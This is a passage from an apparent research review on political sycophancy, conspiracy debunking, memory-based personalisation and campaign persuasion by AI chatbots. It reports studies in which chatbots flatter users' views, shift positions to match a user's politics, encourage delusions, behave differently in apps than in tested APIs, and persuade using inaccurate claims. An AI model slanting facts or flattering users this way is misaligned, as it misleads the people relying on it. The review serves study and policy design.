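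The third experiment is the most useful for designers because it tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. The agreeable chatbot left people more extreme than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but the two had similar effects on extremity when neither did. One-sided facts therefore caused most of the increase in extremity, while validation caused most of the enjoyment. A company might be able to keep much of what users like about an agreeable chatbot, such as its warmth, and still give them facts that support the other side.

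### What works on conspiracy theories

The best evidence that contradiction can change minds comes from research on conspiracy theories. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 believers. Each described a theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence in a personalised conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The conversations worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs, although influential theories had held that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs.

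In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one element at a time to find out why. The 1,290 people in their first experiment started with an average belief in the theory of about 82 out of 100, and rated their belief again straight after the conversation.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
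| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other differences could be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of six or seven points, more than half the full effect. A warning might therefore reduce the effect somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

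A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, included a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory, by 11.8 after a single tailored message, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The single message had most of the effect of a full conversation, which matters because many people will ask an AI adviser only one question. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) similarly reports that long or customised AI conversations moderated political views no more than one basic argument did. However, among people who started above the midpoint and had the full conversation, 77% still rated the theory at least as likely to be true as false.

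*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the result also holds when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* extends it to health and to Claude Sonnet 4.0, and *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extends it to antisemitism. Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in several of these studies, so replications by unconnected teams would be especially valuable.

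Old conspiracy theories are in one respect an easy test for a chatbot, because its training data already contains decades of rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on new theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited 472 people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 within days of the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Conversations with the chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points in each case compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on rebuttal and more on pointing out how little anyone knew yet.

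The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about him. A month after the Kirk conversations, the researchers found no effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

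The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without safeguards gave similar results, and its users found it more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it.

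The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims it made while promoting a theory fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Debunking worked about as well as before. Another model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. If a company told its chatbot to challenge users without also requiring accuracy, the chatbot would therefore talk some of them out of correct beliefs. Requiring accuracy would reduce this risk but not remove it, since the mostly accurate arguments still moved people towards theories that were nearly all false.

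### Chatbots that defy party stereotypes

A chatbot can also challenge what users assume about the parties, without disputing their opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and explain their position. Each then talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers independently varied whether the chatbot agreed with the participant and whether it claimed to belong to the same party, which made four versions.

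A Democrat who opposes the tariffs might have met someone whose view she would expect, either a fellow Democrat who also opposed them or a Republican who supported them. Or she might have met a Democrat who supported them or a Republican who opposed them. Kim and colleagues predicted that the last two would reduce polarisation most, because they break the link between a person's party and opinions.

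Before the conversations, participants felt on average 47.5 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other one. Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them, talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them narrowed this gap by 5.3 degrees, mostly because participants felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed with them narrowed it by 3.1 degrees, mostly because they felt colder towards their own party. Judged only by the gap, both conversations were successes, but only the one with the agreeing opponent made participants like either party more.

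The disagreeing opponent also narrowed the gap by 3 degrees. This effect disappeared when the researchers left out participants who had misunderstood the chatbot's position, and it may have been due to the chatbot's unusual civility. Together, the two surprising versions did better than the two predictable ones by 2.7 degrees, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Participants' own positions did not become more or less extreme in any version.

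When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the improvements had disappeared. The only remaining effect was that people who had met the disagreeing ally saw their own party as further from their views.

An AI adviser could not honestly pretend to be a Republican, as this design requires, but it could give users the same information from a poll. Someone who opposes the tariffs, for example, might be surprised to learn how many Republicans share her doubts. Nobody has yet shown that a statistic works as well as a conversation with a simulated Republican.

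### Debate or discussion?

Teachers who run class debates often have students argue against their own opinions, because defending those opinions might entrench them. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether this practice carries over to AI. They assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, either in a debate it tried to win or in a discussion where it looked for common ground. The remaining 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers invited participants back 14 days later to repeat the exercise on another issue, and 350 completed both sessions.

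Contrary to the classroom advice, people who defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view, by 0.20 SD. The difference between how they saw people who agreed and disagreed with them also shrank by 0.21 SD more. This is probably because those playing devil's advocate heard an eloquent chatbot defend what they already believed. Debate and the friendlier discussion style worked about equally well for people defending their own view, but discussion worked better for people arguing against it.

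The warmer feelings had faded by the second session. But when they returned, people who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher on a measure of how readily they take other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future research because they had not planned the analysis. Defending one's own view against the chatbot also lowered support for democratic norms compared with writing an essay. That finding is uncertain too, because few people wrote essays and 44% of participants started with the highest possible score, which made a decline easier to detect than an improvement.

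A chatbot's manners affect whether people will talk to it again more than whether they moderate their views. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had chatbots argue against 1,035 Americans on whichever of four issues they felt most strongly about. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the user's points, hedged its own and asked questions. A control group talked about firefighters. Across the two experiments, both arguing versions reduced how extreme people's views were by just under 0.3 SD, although in the first experiment alone the groups did not differ significantly. Compared with the blunt version, the polite one left people 0.55 SD warmer towards those who disagreed with them, 1.35 SD more willing to talk to the same chatbot again and somewhat more willing to talk to a human opponent.

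### When do people dig in?

If contradiction made people with strong views more stubborn, a chatbot that challenged its users would do most harm to those it was meant to help. The evidence for this effect comes from a small exploratory study by Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. In 2024 they asked 336 Americans how much the government should spend on defence, had each talk to one of three chatbots, and then asked again. All three chatbots used the same budget facts, but one was neutral, one framed the facts to favour lower spending, and one framed them to favour higher spending.

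On average, people moved in the direction the chatbot favoured, but some moved in the opposite direction when its framing clashed with their values. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, hardening their original positions.

The study measured a clash of values, not how extreme people's views were, so it does not show that extremists are more likely to hold on to their views when challenged. Other results suggest they are not. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among the most convinced fifth, and Hruschka and Appel chose each person's most extreme opinion. Wise and colleagues also note that large replications have rarely found that factual corrections backfire. Their study covers only one issue, and 178 of the 514 people they recruited did not finish or could not be included.

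A plausible reading is that people accept unwelcome facts more easily than unwelcome values. A liberal can consider a chatbot's figures on how much other countries spend on their armies while keeping her values, but to accept its claim that a strong army is what makes a country great, she would have to become a different sort of person. Even if challenges rarely backfire, designers can have chatbots challenge users with evidence and, where values are involved, start from ones the user already holds.

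### What a challenging default could look like

The mildest option is to correct false premises. If the user asks why the tariffs have doubled factory employment, the chatbot should first say that they haven't. The conspiracy studies support this option, and it requires no theory of what people ought to think. But it covers only claims with a settled answer, so it would not challenge a user whose facts are all true but all support one side.

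The chatbot could also give her the strongest opposing case. After helping with the letter about factory announcements, it might point out that economists would ask how many jobs were lost at firms that buy imported steel. The experiments by Rathje, Zhu, and Hruschka and their colleagues all suggest that this moderates opinions, at least for a while. But because the chatbot opposes whatever the user believes, it moderates well-founded views as well as foolish ones, unless it also says how good the opposing case is.

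The chatbot could instead ask what would change her mind. She might answer that she would stop supporting the tariffs if factory employment were no higher in two years. Because she set that test herself, she would find it much harder to dismiss as the company's bias. The evidence for this approach is thin because nobody has tested the question separately. In their first experiment, Hruschka and Appel compared versions of a polite chatbot with and without questions. They found no difference between the two, so they dropped the version without questions from their second experiment. However, their questions mainly showed interest in the user's view and did not ask for evidence against it.

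Challenging users only when they ask is the most respectful option and probably the least effective. A button marked "What would a critic say?" would appeal to people who already wonder about that. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased, so many of the people who most need the button would see no reason to press it.

These options can be combined. A chatbot could correct false premises every time, mention one serious objection when someone asks it to assess a policy, and offer the full opposing case as a follow-up. It would not need to interrupt someone who only wants a letter proofread. OpenAI's Model Spec already rules out changing the facts to please a user. It is harder to decide what a chatbot should do when the user has asked for neither an assessment nor an objection.

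### Does a company have the right to change minds?

A user who asks an AI adviser for help with a letter to her senator has not asked it to review her opinion. If a friend argued with her anyway, she could argue back, weigh his motives or stop asking him for help. If a company makes its adviser argue with users, it imposes that choice on hundreds of millions of people who did not make it and cannot vote it out. Even a well-meant attempt to make users' opinions more moderate requires someone to decide which opinions need changing, and most people would object to the attempt if their political opponents ran the company.

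Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had a chatbot persuade Americans to take more moderate views on support for Ukraine. Across two experiments with 811 and 838 people, chatbots reduced polarisation about as well as paid human persuaders and written texts, and the effects persisted after a month. Hruschka and Appel also included Ukraine among their topics, because they considered moderation on it a reasonable democratic goal. But someone who thinks that half the aid would mean defeat has no reason to think the midpoint wiser than her own position. Hruschka and Appel accept that some debates should not be depolarised, such as those in which a minority is demanding equal rights, and that a moderating chatbot might persuade people to see merit in the views of the minority's oppressors. A company would have to decide, for every issue in every country, whether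 the debate should be depolarised.

The case for challenging users is that a company can't stay out of the argument, because its chatbot has to choose what to mention when it answers a political question. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts push people towards extremes, so a default that never brings up opposing views also changes minds, though less visibly, because users take it for neutral.

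A company needs users' permission if its chatbot is meant to move them to the centre, or anywhere else. If the chatbot instead answers a question with the relevant evidence, including the unwelcome part, the company can say it is serving the user's own purpose, since someone who asks how the tariffs have affected the country presumably wants to know. *Just the Facts* suggests that a company would give up little by aiming only to inform, because the chatbot told only to inform reduced belief as much as the one told to persuade.

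That argument has a gap, though, because the informing chatbot still supplied counterarguments, and the researchers had already decided that the theories deserved them. Calling the challenge "information" does not settle who chooses the facts. Few people will dispute the choice when the subject is a conspiracy theory that investigators have examined for decades, but many will when it is whether tariffs are worth their cost. The company should have to meet stricter conditions on disputed questions like that. It could tell users that the chatbot challenges their views, let them switch this off, and publish tests showing that it challenges supporters and opponents of a policy equally hard. Telling users seems to make the challenge little less persuasive. In the conspiracy experiment, people who knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds moved only about 2 points less than those who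 did not, and that difference could be due to chance.

### Would users leave?

A simpler reason companies may hesitate is that people enjoy agreement about politics as well as about their personal quarrels. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants were most satisfied with the member of their own party who agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.8 points lower when the ally disagreed and 0.7 lower when the opponent disagreed, but only 0.3 lower when the opponent agreed. People seem to mind having their opinions contradicted more than having their assumptions about the other party contradicted.

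However, in a survey cited in *Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026), 77% of respondents said they wished AI did a better job of offering alternative viewpoints and corrective information. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. Respondents could say this without having to accept any correction themselves, and many may have been thinking of corrections to other people's opinions.

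Challenge also need not be as unpopular as the experiments make it look. Rathje and colleagues offered people a choice between a chatbot that agreed with them and one built to disagree, but a company could instead add a single objection to an otherwise helpful answer. Hruschka and Appel's polite chatbot argued against people's strongest opinions, and those people were still fairly willing to talk to it again, which suggests that much of the resistance is to bluntness. Walter found that, on some measures, people enjoyed arguing with a chatbot more than other forms of persuasion.

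None of this shows how many people would cancel a subscription. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money, and had no rival chatbot to switch to. A company could find out by giving a random sample of its users a more challenging version for several months and counting how many stayed. It would need to count separately the users who stayed but stopped asking about politics, because they would look like satisfied customers while getting their political information elsewhere.

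## Should the adviser know who is asking?

A chatbot can flatter or challenge a user's politics only if it has some idea what those politics are. Companies mostly collect that information for other reasons. If a chatbot remembers that a user runs a bakery, it can explain tariffs to her using the price of imported butter. But its memory may also reveal that she likes the tariffs, and that should not change the employment figures it gives her.

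### How a chatbot learns about its user

ChatGPT's memory depends less and less on what users ask it to keep. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, the original 2024 version saved notes only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that picks out details that came up naturally in past chats. The 2026 version combines many conversations into a picture of the user and revises it over time, so after July it records that the user went to Singapore.

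According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on the user's custom instructions, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on her plan and region. It can use the name on her account too. Remembered details can shape the wording of a web search, so they may affect both which pages ChatGPT relies on and how it phrases its answer.

Most users have probably never read what ChatGPT has stored about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About half contained psychological insights about the user. About 84% of the entries came directly from what users had said.

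A chatbot can also pick up a user's politics from the wording of a question. Writing "death tax" instead of "estate tax", for example, is a strong hint. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that their positions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale depending on which side's vocabulary the question used. The difference was 1.14 points when the question took one side's assumptions for granted. Telling a model about the user had a similar effect, and the user's stated ideology mattered much more than race, gender, age or education.

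### Princeton's audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts

Outsiders don't know exactly how ChatGPT builds its memories or selects from them, so the Center for Information Technology Policy used people's own accounts instead of feeding invented memories to a model. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026 it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that put the researchers' questions to ChatGPT and recorded the replies. Participants also told the researchers which party they supported, but this was not passed on to ChatGPT, which could know it only from earlier use.

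The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated the four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, so a researcher who asked only once in each setting could not tell whether a difference came from memory or from chance. Suppose the two answers without memory score 0 and −0.5, and the two with memory score −1 and −1.5. An answer with memory differs from one without by 1 point on average. But two answers in the same setting already differ by half a point, so only the other half point is evidence that memory made a difference.

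Across all participants, this excess difference was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so memory did change the answers. This measure doesn't capture direction, so the researchers also compared the answers with each participant's party, and found that memory moved them 0.10 SD towards the participant's own side. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for openly recommended a candidate. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four. Tone and sources did not differ substantially, although the Center for Information Technology Policy notes that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasised.

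This effect is small. A shift of 0.10 SD is about 0.08 points, so memory would move the answers of a typical Democrat and a typical Republican about 0.17 points further apart on a scale that is six points long. By the reasoning behind Burn-Murdoch's formula, that is far too little to polarise two users.

An average can hide large individual changes. If one answer in 36 moved three points towards the user's side and the rest did not move, the average would be the same 0.08. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer that scored 0 without memory. With memory, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The researchers published this case as an illustration, and their first results do not show how common such jumps are.

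Personalisation can also make an answer more balanced by moving it towards the user's side. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer that the judges rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so personalisation moved the answer towards his party and, by their ratings, made it neutral.

Not all tailoring is sycophancy. If someone asks whom to vote for, an answer that takes account of her illness or her job may be better advice. That defence is weaker for questions about news, where memory changed the slant most. One of the questions was what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron, and the facts of a rally do not depend on who is asking.

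The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The audit covered one product over four days and included only people willing to install an extension that recorded their chats. It may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, because ChatGPT could still see some personal details with memory off, and because the researchers wrote the questions, so the wording held no clues about the user. Above all, the audit measured answers, so it cannot show whether any participants changed their minds.

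The effect would matter more if it grew as memory improved, if people received slightly slanted answers every day for years, or if the large shifts occurred mostly among the people who rely on ChatGPT most. Other studies provide some evidence on the first possibility.

### When the chatbot knows more

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. The students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models these conversations, or a short profile based on them, and compared the models' answers with those the same models gave without any information about the user.

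In part of their study, Jain and colleagues used personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint of this. Without any background on the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36% of the time. Adding the user's profile raised these rates by 45 and 33 percentage points. The full conversations contained more information but raised them by only 12 and 2 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may have mattered more than the information. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewriting a few sentences in the system prompt. GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase with either, so memory does not have to make a model more agreeable.

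In the political part, two models each explained one policy the government could adopt on topics such as trade, immigration and abortion, and students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the students' conversations did not significantly change the ratings on average. But the explanations moved closer to the views of students whose politics the model had guessed correctly, and ratings rose by a quarter to half a point when the guess was very accurate. GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude's for 45%, even though few of the conversations were about politics.

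This offers modest support for the worry that mirroring will increase as memory improves. The study included few students, and Jain and colleagues built their own memory system because they could not test those of commercial products. They also did not try the profiles on political questions, which is unfortunate because the profiles had the largest effect on personal advice.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots much clearer signals in *AI Pandering*. A language model played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The users never named their ideology, but what they said revealed it. The chatbots adjusted how much they agreed, which news sources they recommended, and how confident they sounded about the same facts. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, most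 strongly when that user's views were extreme, and occasionally encouraged users to act on their views.

That figure measures how often the chatbots moved, not how far. Invented users may also reveal their opinions more consistently than real people, who wander off the subject. Even so, the Princeton audit found only a tiny slant when participants sent neutral questions written by someone else, while the chatbots in *AI Pandering* adapted quickly to users who talked about their views. This suggests that most of the tailoring happens within a conversation, where switching memory off would not prevent it.

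The most dramatic shifts come from a Brazilian study, *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (2026). Soares, de Almeida and colleagues used language models to help write 56 pairs of opposing political statements, and asked 21 models how strongly they agreed with each statement. They repeated the questions after telling the models that the user identified with the left or with the right. All 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's side. Most favoured the left-wing statements when told nothing about the user, but the right-wing ones when told the user was on the right. The shifts were largest on the economy and security and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions, perhaps because developers train models to be firmer on the last two subjects.

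Soares and colleagues rank models by how far their answers shifted depending on who was asking, so a model that agrees with almost everything can look independent. Llama 3.1 8B was among the steadiest models, but it agreed with more than 90% of statements whoever was asking. Since the statements came in opposing pairs, it must often have agreed with both sides. The method also exaggerates the shift a user would see, because the models had to choose one of five levels of agreement and could not explain themselves. A chatbot writing several paragraphs can describe both sides.

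These findings are consistent with each other if models respond strongly to a user's politics but usually have little information about them. If a chatbot's memory contains mostly recipes and spreadsheet formulas, it has few political views to mirror. The tiny effect in Princeton's audit could therefore grow without any change to the model if users told it more about themselves.

### Why the app may behave differently from the model

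Soares and colleagues sent their questions through an API, the programming interface that developers use, with no memory or earlier conversation. Most research on chatbots uses this method because it is cheap and easy to repeat. It shows how the model responds to a particular cue, but the app may respond differently.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One test describes a dispute twice, reversing the blame in the second version, and counts how often the model sides with the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, and one setting of Gemini 3 Flash did it 19 points more often. Testing only the API would have underestimated how sycophantic these two models are in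 the app.

Memory cannot explain these gaps, because the researchers had turned it off. They also added publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to the API requests, but the average gap in scores across all their tests barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, or the companies may have been running slightly different models in the apps and the API, but outsiders cannot tell which.

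The difference between API and app results does not always go in the same direction, so researchers cannot simply correct for it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a model play a troubled or conspiratorial user in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o flattered the user and encouraged the user's delusions nearly twice as much through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. When they retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. An audit can therefore go out of date without the company announcing any change.

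Even a test of the app may show only how it answers one user. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) had 800 people ask their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts predetermined questions, and found that the same question could produce markedly different answers for different people. The companies' own bias tests use prompts with no personal history, so they cannot detect these differences.

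### Forget, disclose or hold the facts constant

The simplest precaution is to switch memory off whenever a question is political. The user can already do this by starting a temporary chat and choosing the "Unpersonalized" setting, but she has to think of it beforehand. If the company did it automatically, it would have to decide which questions are political. A question about a Senate race obviously is, but one about rent or a school's reading list may not be. The chatbot would also lose useful information, such as which state she votes in. What she said in the conversation would still affect its answers, and that seems to be the larger influence.

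A gentler version would be to give everyone much the same answer first. Sarah Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it might be better to "start with a fairly generic answer" and let the conversation develop from there. A user who wanted an answer about bakeries could then say that she runs one, and she would know what she had told the chatbot.

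Companies could also tell users when memory has influenced an answer, as ChatGPT partly does. Below a reply, it may list past chats, saved memories or emails that contributed, although OpenAI says the list may leave out some of what shaped the response. Shared links to a conversation also omit the list, so a friend who receives a political answer this way cannot see that ChatGPT tailored it to the sender.

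Even from a complete list, the user would learn only that ChatGPT had used her letter praising the tariffs, not what difference the letter made to the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation of their results suggests that people can correct for flattery if they know its direction and size. A button that produced a second answer without memory would be more useful, because she could compare the two. This would double the computing needed, but only when someone pressed the button. Jain and colleagues propose that the company run a similar check, in which the system compares its answer with one written without any background information and looks for excessive agreement.

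The most attractive principle is to adapt the explanation but not the facts, although examples are also facts, and choosing different ones for different people could still push their views further apart. The baker and a steelworker could both get the same figures for jobs and prices, with a worked example about butter for one and steel for the other. Both examples could be accurate and relevant, but the baker's would make tariffs look expensive while her neighbour's would make them look like a way to save jobs. The company could avoid much of this by requiring every answer to include the main evidence on each side, and by letting the adviser use what it remembers about the user to add to that evidence but never to replace it.

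Developers could test for this before releasing a model by giving it invented memories that differ only in the user's politics, asking it the same questions several times, and checking whether the main evidence stays the same. With a little more work, they could write memories that separate what users hope for from what they expect, as in Egorov and Sonin's test. OpenAI's published goals for its memory system are instead to carry useful context forward, follow users' preferences and stay up to date. A vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes, but a model trained to satisfy every remembered preference could easily treat a liking for tariffs the same way. OpenAI needs to test whether its model ignores memories that shouldn't affect the answer.

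### Should users choose a political lens?

Andrew Hall would rather have users openly choose the perspective they get. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines someone asking ChatGPT what she should think about restricting gender-affirming medical care for minors. If the chatbot infers from her history, without telling her, that she cares about trans inclusion and gives her the best case against restrictions, its answer will seem wise to her. But she may never learn that several European countries have introduced stricter guidelines. Hall would have the chatbot offer her a menu of perspectives, such as an LGBTQ+ rights perspective or a socially conservative one.

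He mainly argues that companies are bad at guessing what people want from a political conversation. A user may be ambivalent, angry or just testing the chatbot, and a system that tries to infer what she wants will drift towards agreeing with her. He also expects people to lose trust in chatbots if they discover that the answers were secretly adapted to them. A lens that the user chooses herself may slant the answers just as much, but she knows about the slant.

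Hall built a rough prototype that first gives a neutral answer, using instructions he drew from the companies' own system prompts, and then offers answers to the same question from several ideological perspectives. He also outlines three ways to build this into a real chatbot. The chatbot could invite the user to see another perspective after a normal answer, though she might never accept. It could show two perspectives side by side, but somebody must choose which two, and many users would find the extra text annoying. Or it could have her select a perspective from a marketplace before she starts, which is the most explicit choice and the most cumbersome. Political groups could write their own perspectives, which would reduce the risk of caricature. Hall discloses that he receives consulting income from Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

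One objection is that people will choose the lens they already agree with and leave it on, so that they end up in an echo chamber they have chosen. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, and there is no reason to expect a menu to change that preference. Declared lenses could also make the problem worse. A stated ideology was the strongest personal cue in *Framing the Narrative*, and a single sentence about the user's politics moved every model in the Brazilian study. By comparison, ChatGPT's quiet personalisation moved answers by 0.10 SD. Replacing a weak, hidden slant with a strong, visible one makes sense only if seeing the slant does a lot to protect people.

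Labelling a chatbot's politics may help users allow for its slant. A reader of an openly conservative magazine knows to do this, and she can buy a liberal one as well. Hall's survey found that Democrats and Republicans both rated neutral answers highest, so many users might ignore the menu. But people who choose a partisan magazine often do so because they trust it more, and nobody has measured whether a label makes users more sceptical of a chatbot. Hall acknowledges the risk of echo chambers and suggests that companies study whether users would become better informed.

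Much of the objection applies only to a lens that stays on. A user who reads a neutral answer about tariffs and then asks how a libertarian would see it is doing what a good student does. Her request need not reveal her own politics, because a socialist might ask the same thing out of curiosity. A lens she sets once and forgets is much closer to a standing instruction to agree with her. Hall's idea is therefore most defensible if the neutral answer always comes first, the lens applies to one question, and the system does not save the choice to memory. The lens should also change only how the answer weighs the evidence. An answer through a nationalist lens could give a factory job in Ohio more weight than cheaper shoes, but the number of factory jobs should be the same under every lens.

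## Which political uses do companies forbid, and do the bans work?

A user who picks a nationalist lens knows what she has picked, but she has no say when a campaign uses the same model to write emails to her or to run a chatbot on its website that argues for the tariffs. AI companies' usage policies largely determine whether a campaign may do either. These policies matter because a model can change people's minds when instructed to.

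### How persuasive is a chatbot that is trying to persuade?

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part before their elections in 2025. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical television advertisements. American voters may have been harder to move because they had heard about Trump for nearly a decade. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support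 for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

The models in these experiments relied mostly on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Some of their claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger project that tested which features make a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after. Models whose only other instruction was to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control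 group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when it wrote a 200-word message, and around 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect to 10.6 points. This worked better than any psychological technique the researchers tried, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could make a bigger difference. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

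Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all the models' claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and 78% with other instructions. Telling it to use facts made it produce more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, so it may have run out of accurate ones. Falsehood itself did not seem to help persuade people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining all the most effective features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

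Real campaigns would probably achieve less. Most participants stayed much longer than the two exchanges required to collect their fee, but they had signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, dense political argument with a machine. A campaign that builds its own chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it, whereas ChatGPT and Claude already have users who ask about politics. A campaign would therefore gain more from access to those conversations than from help with its emails.

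### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's rules depend mainly on scale. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events, analyse data or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce emails to voters at scale, personalise advertisements, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. The rules apply to all users, whether or not they work for a campaign.

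OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it will not accept political advertisements during this election cycle. It says its limits on campaigning give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, which suggests it may relax the limits later.

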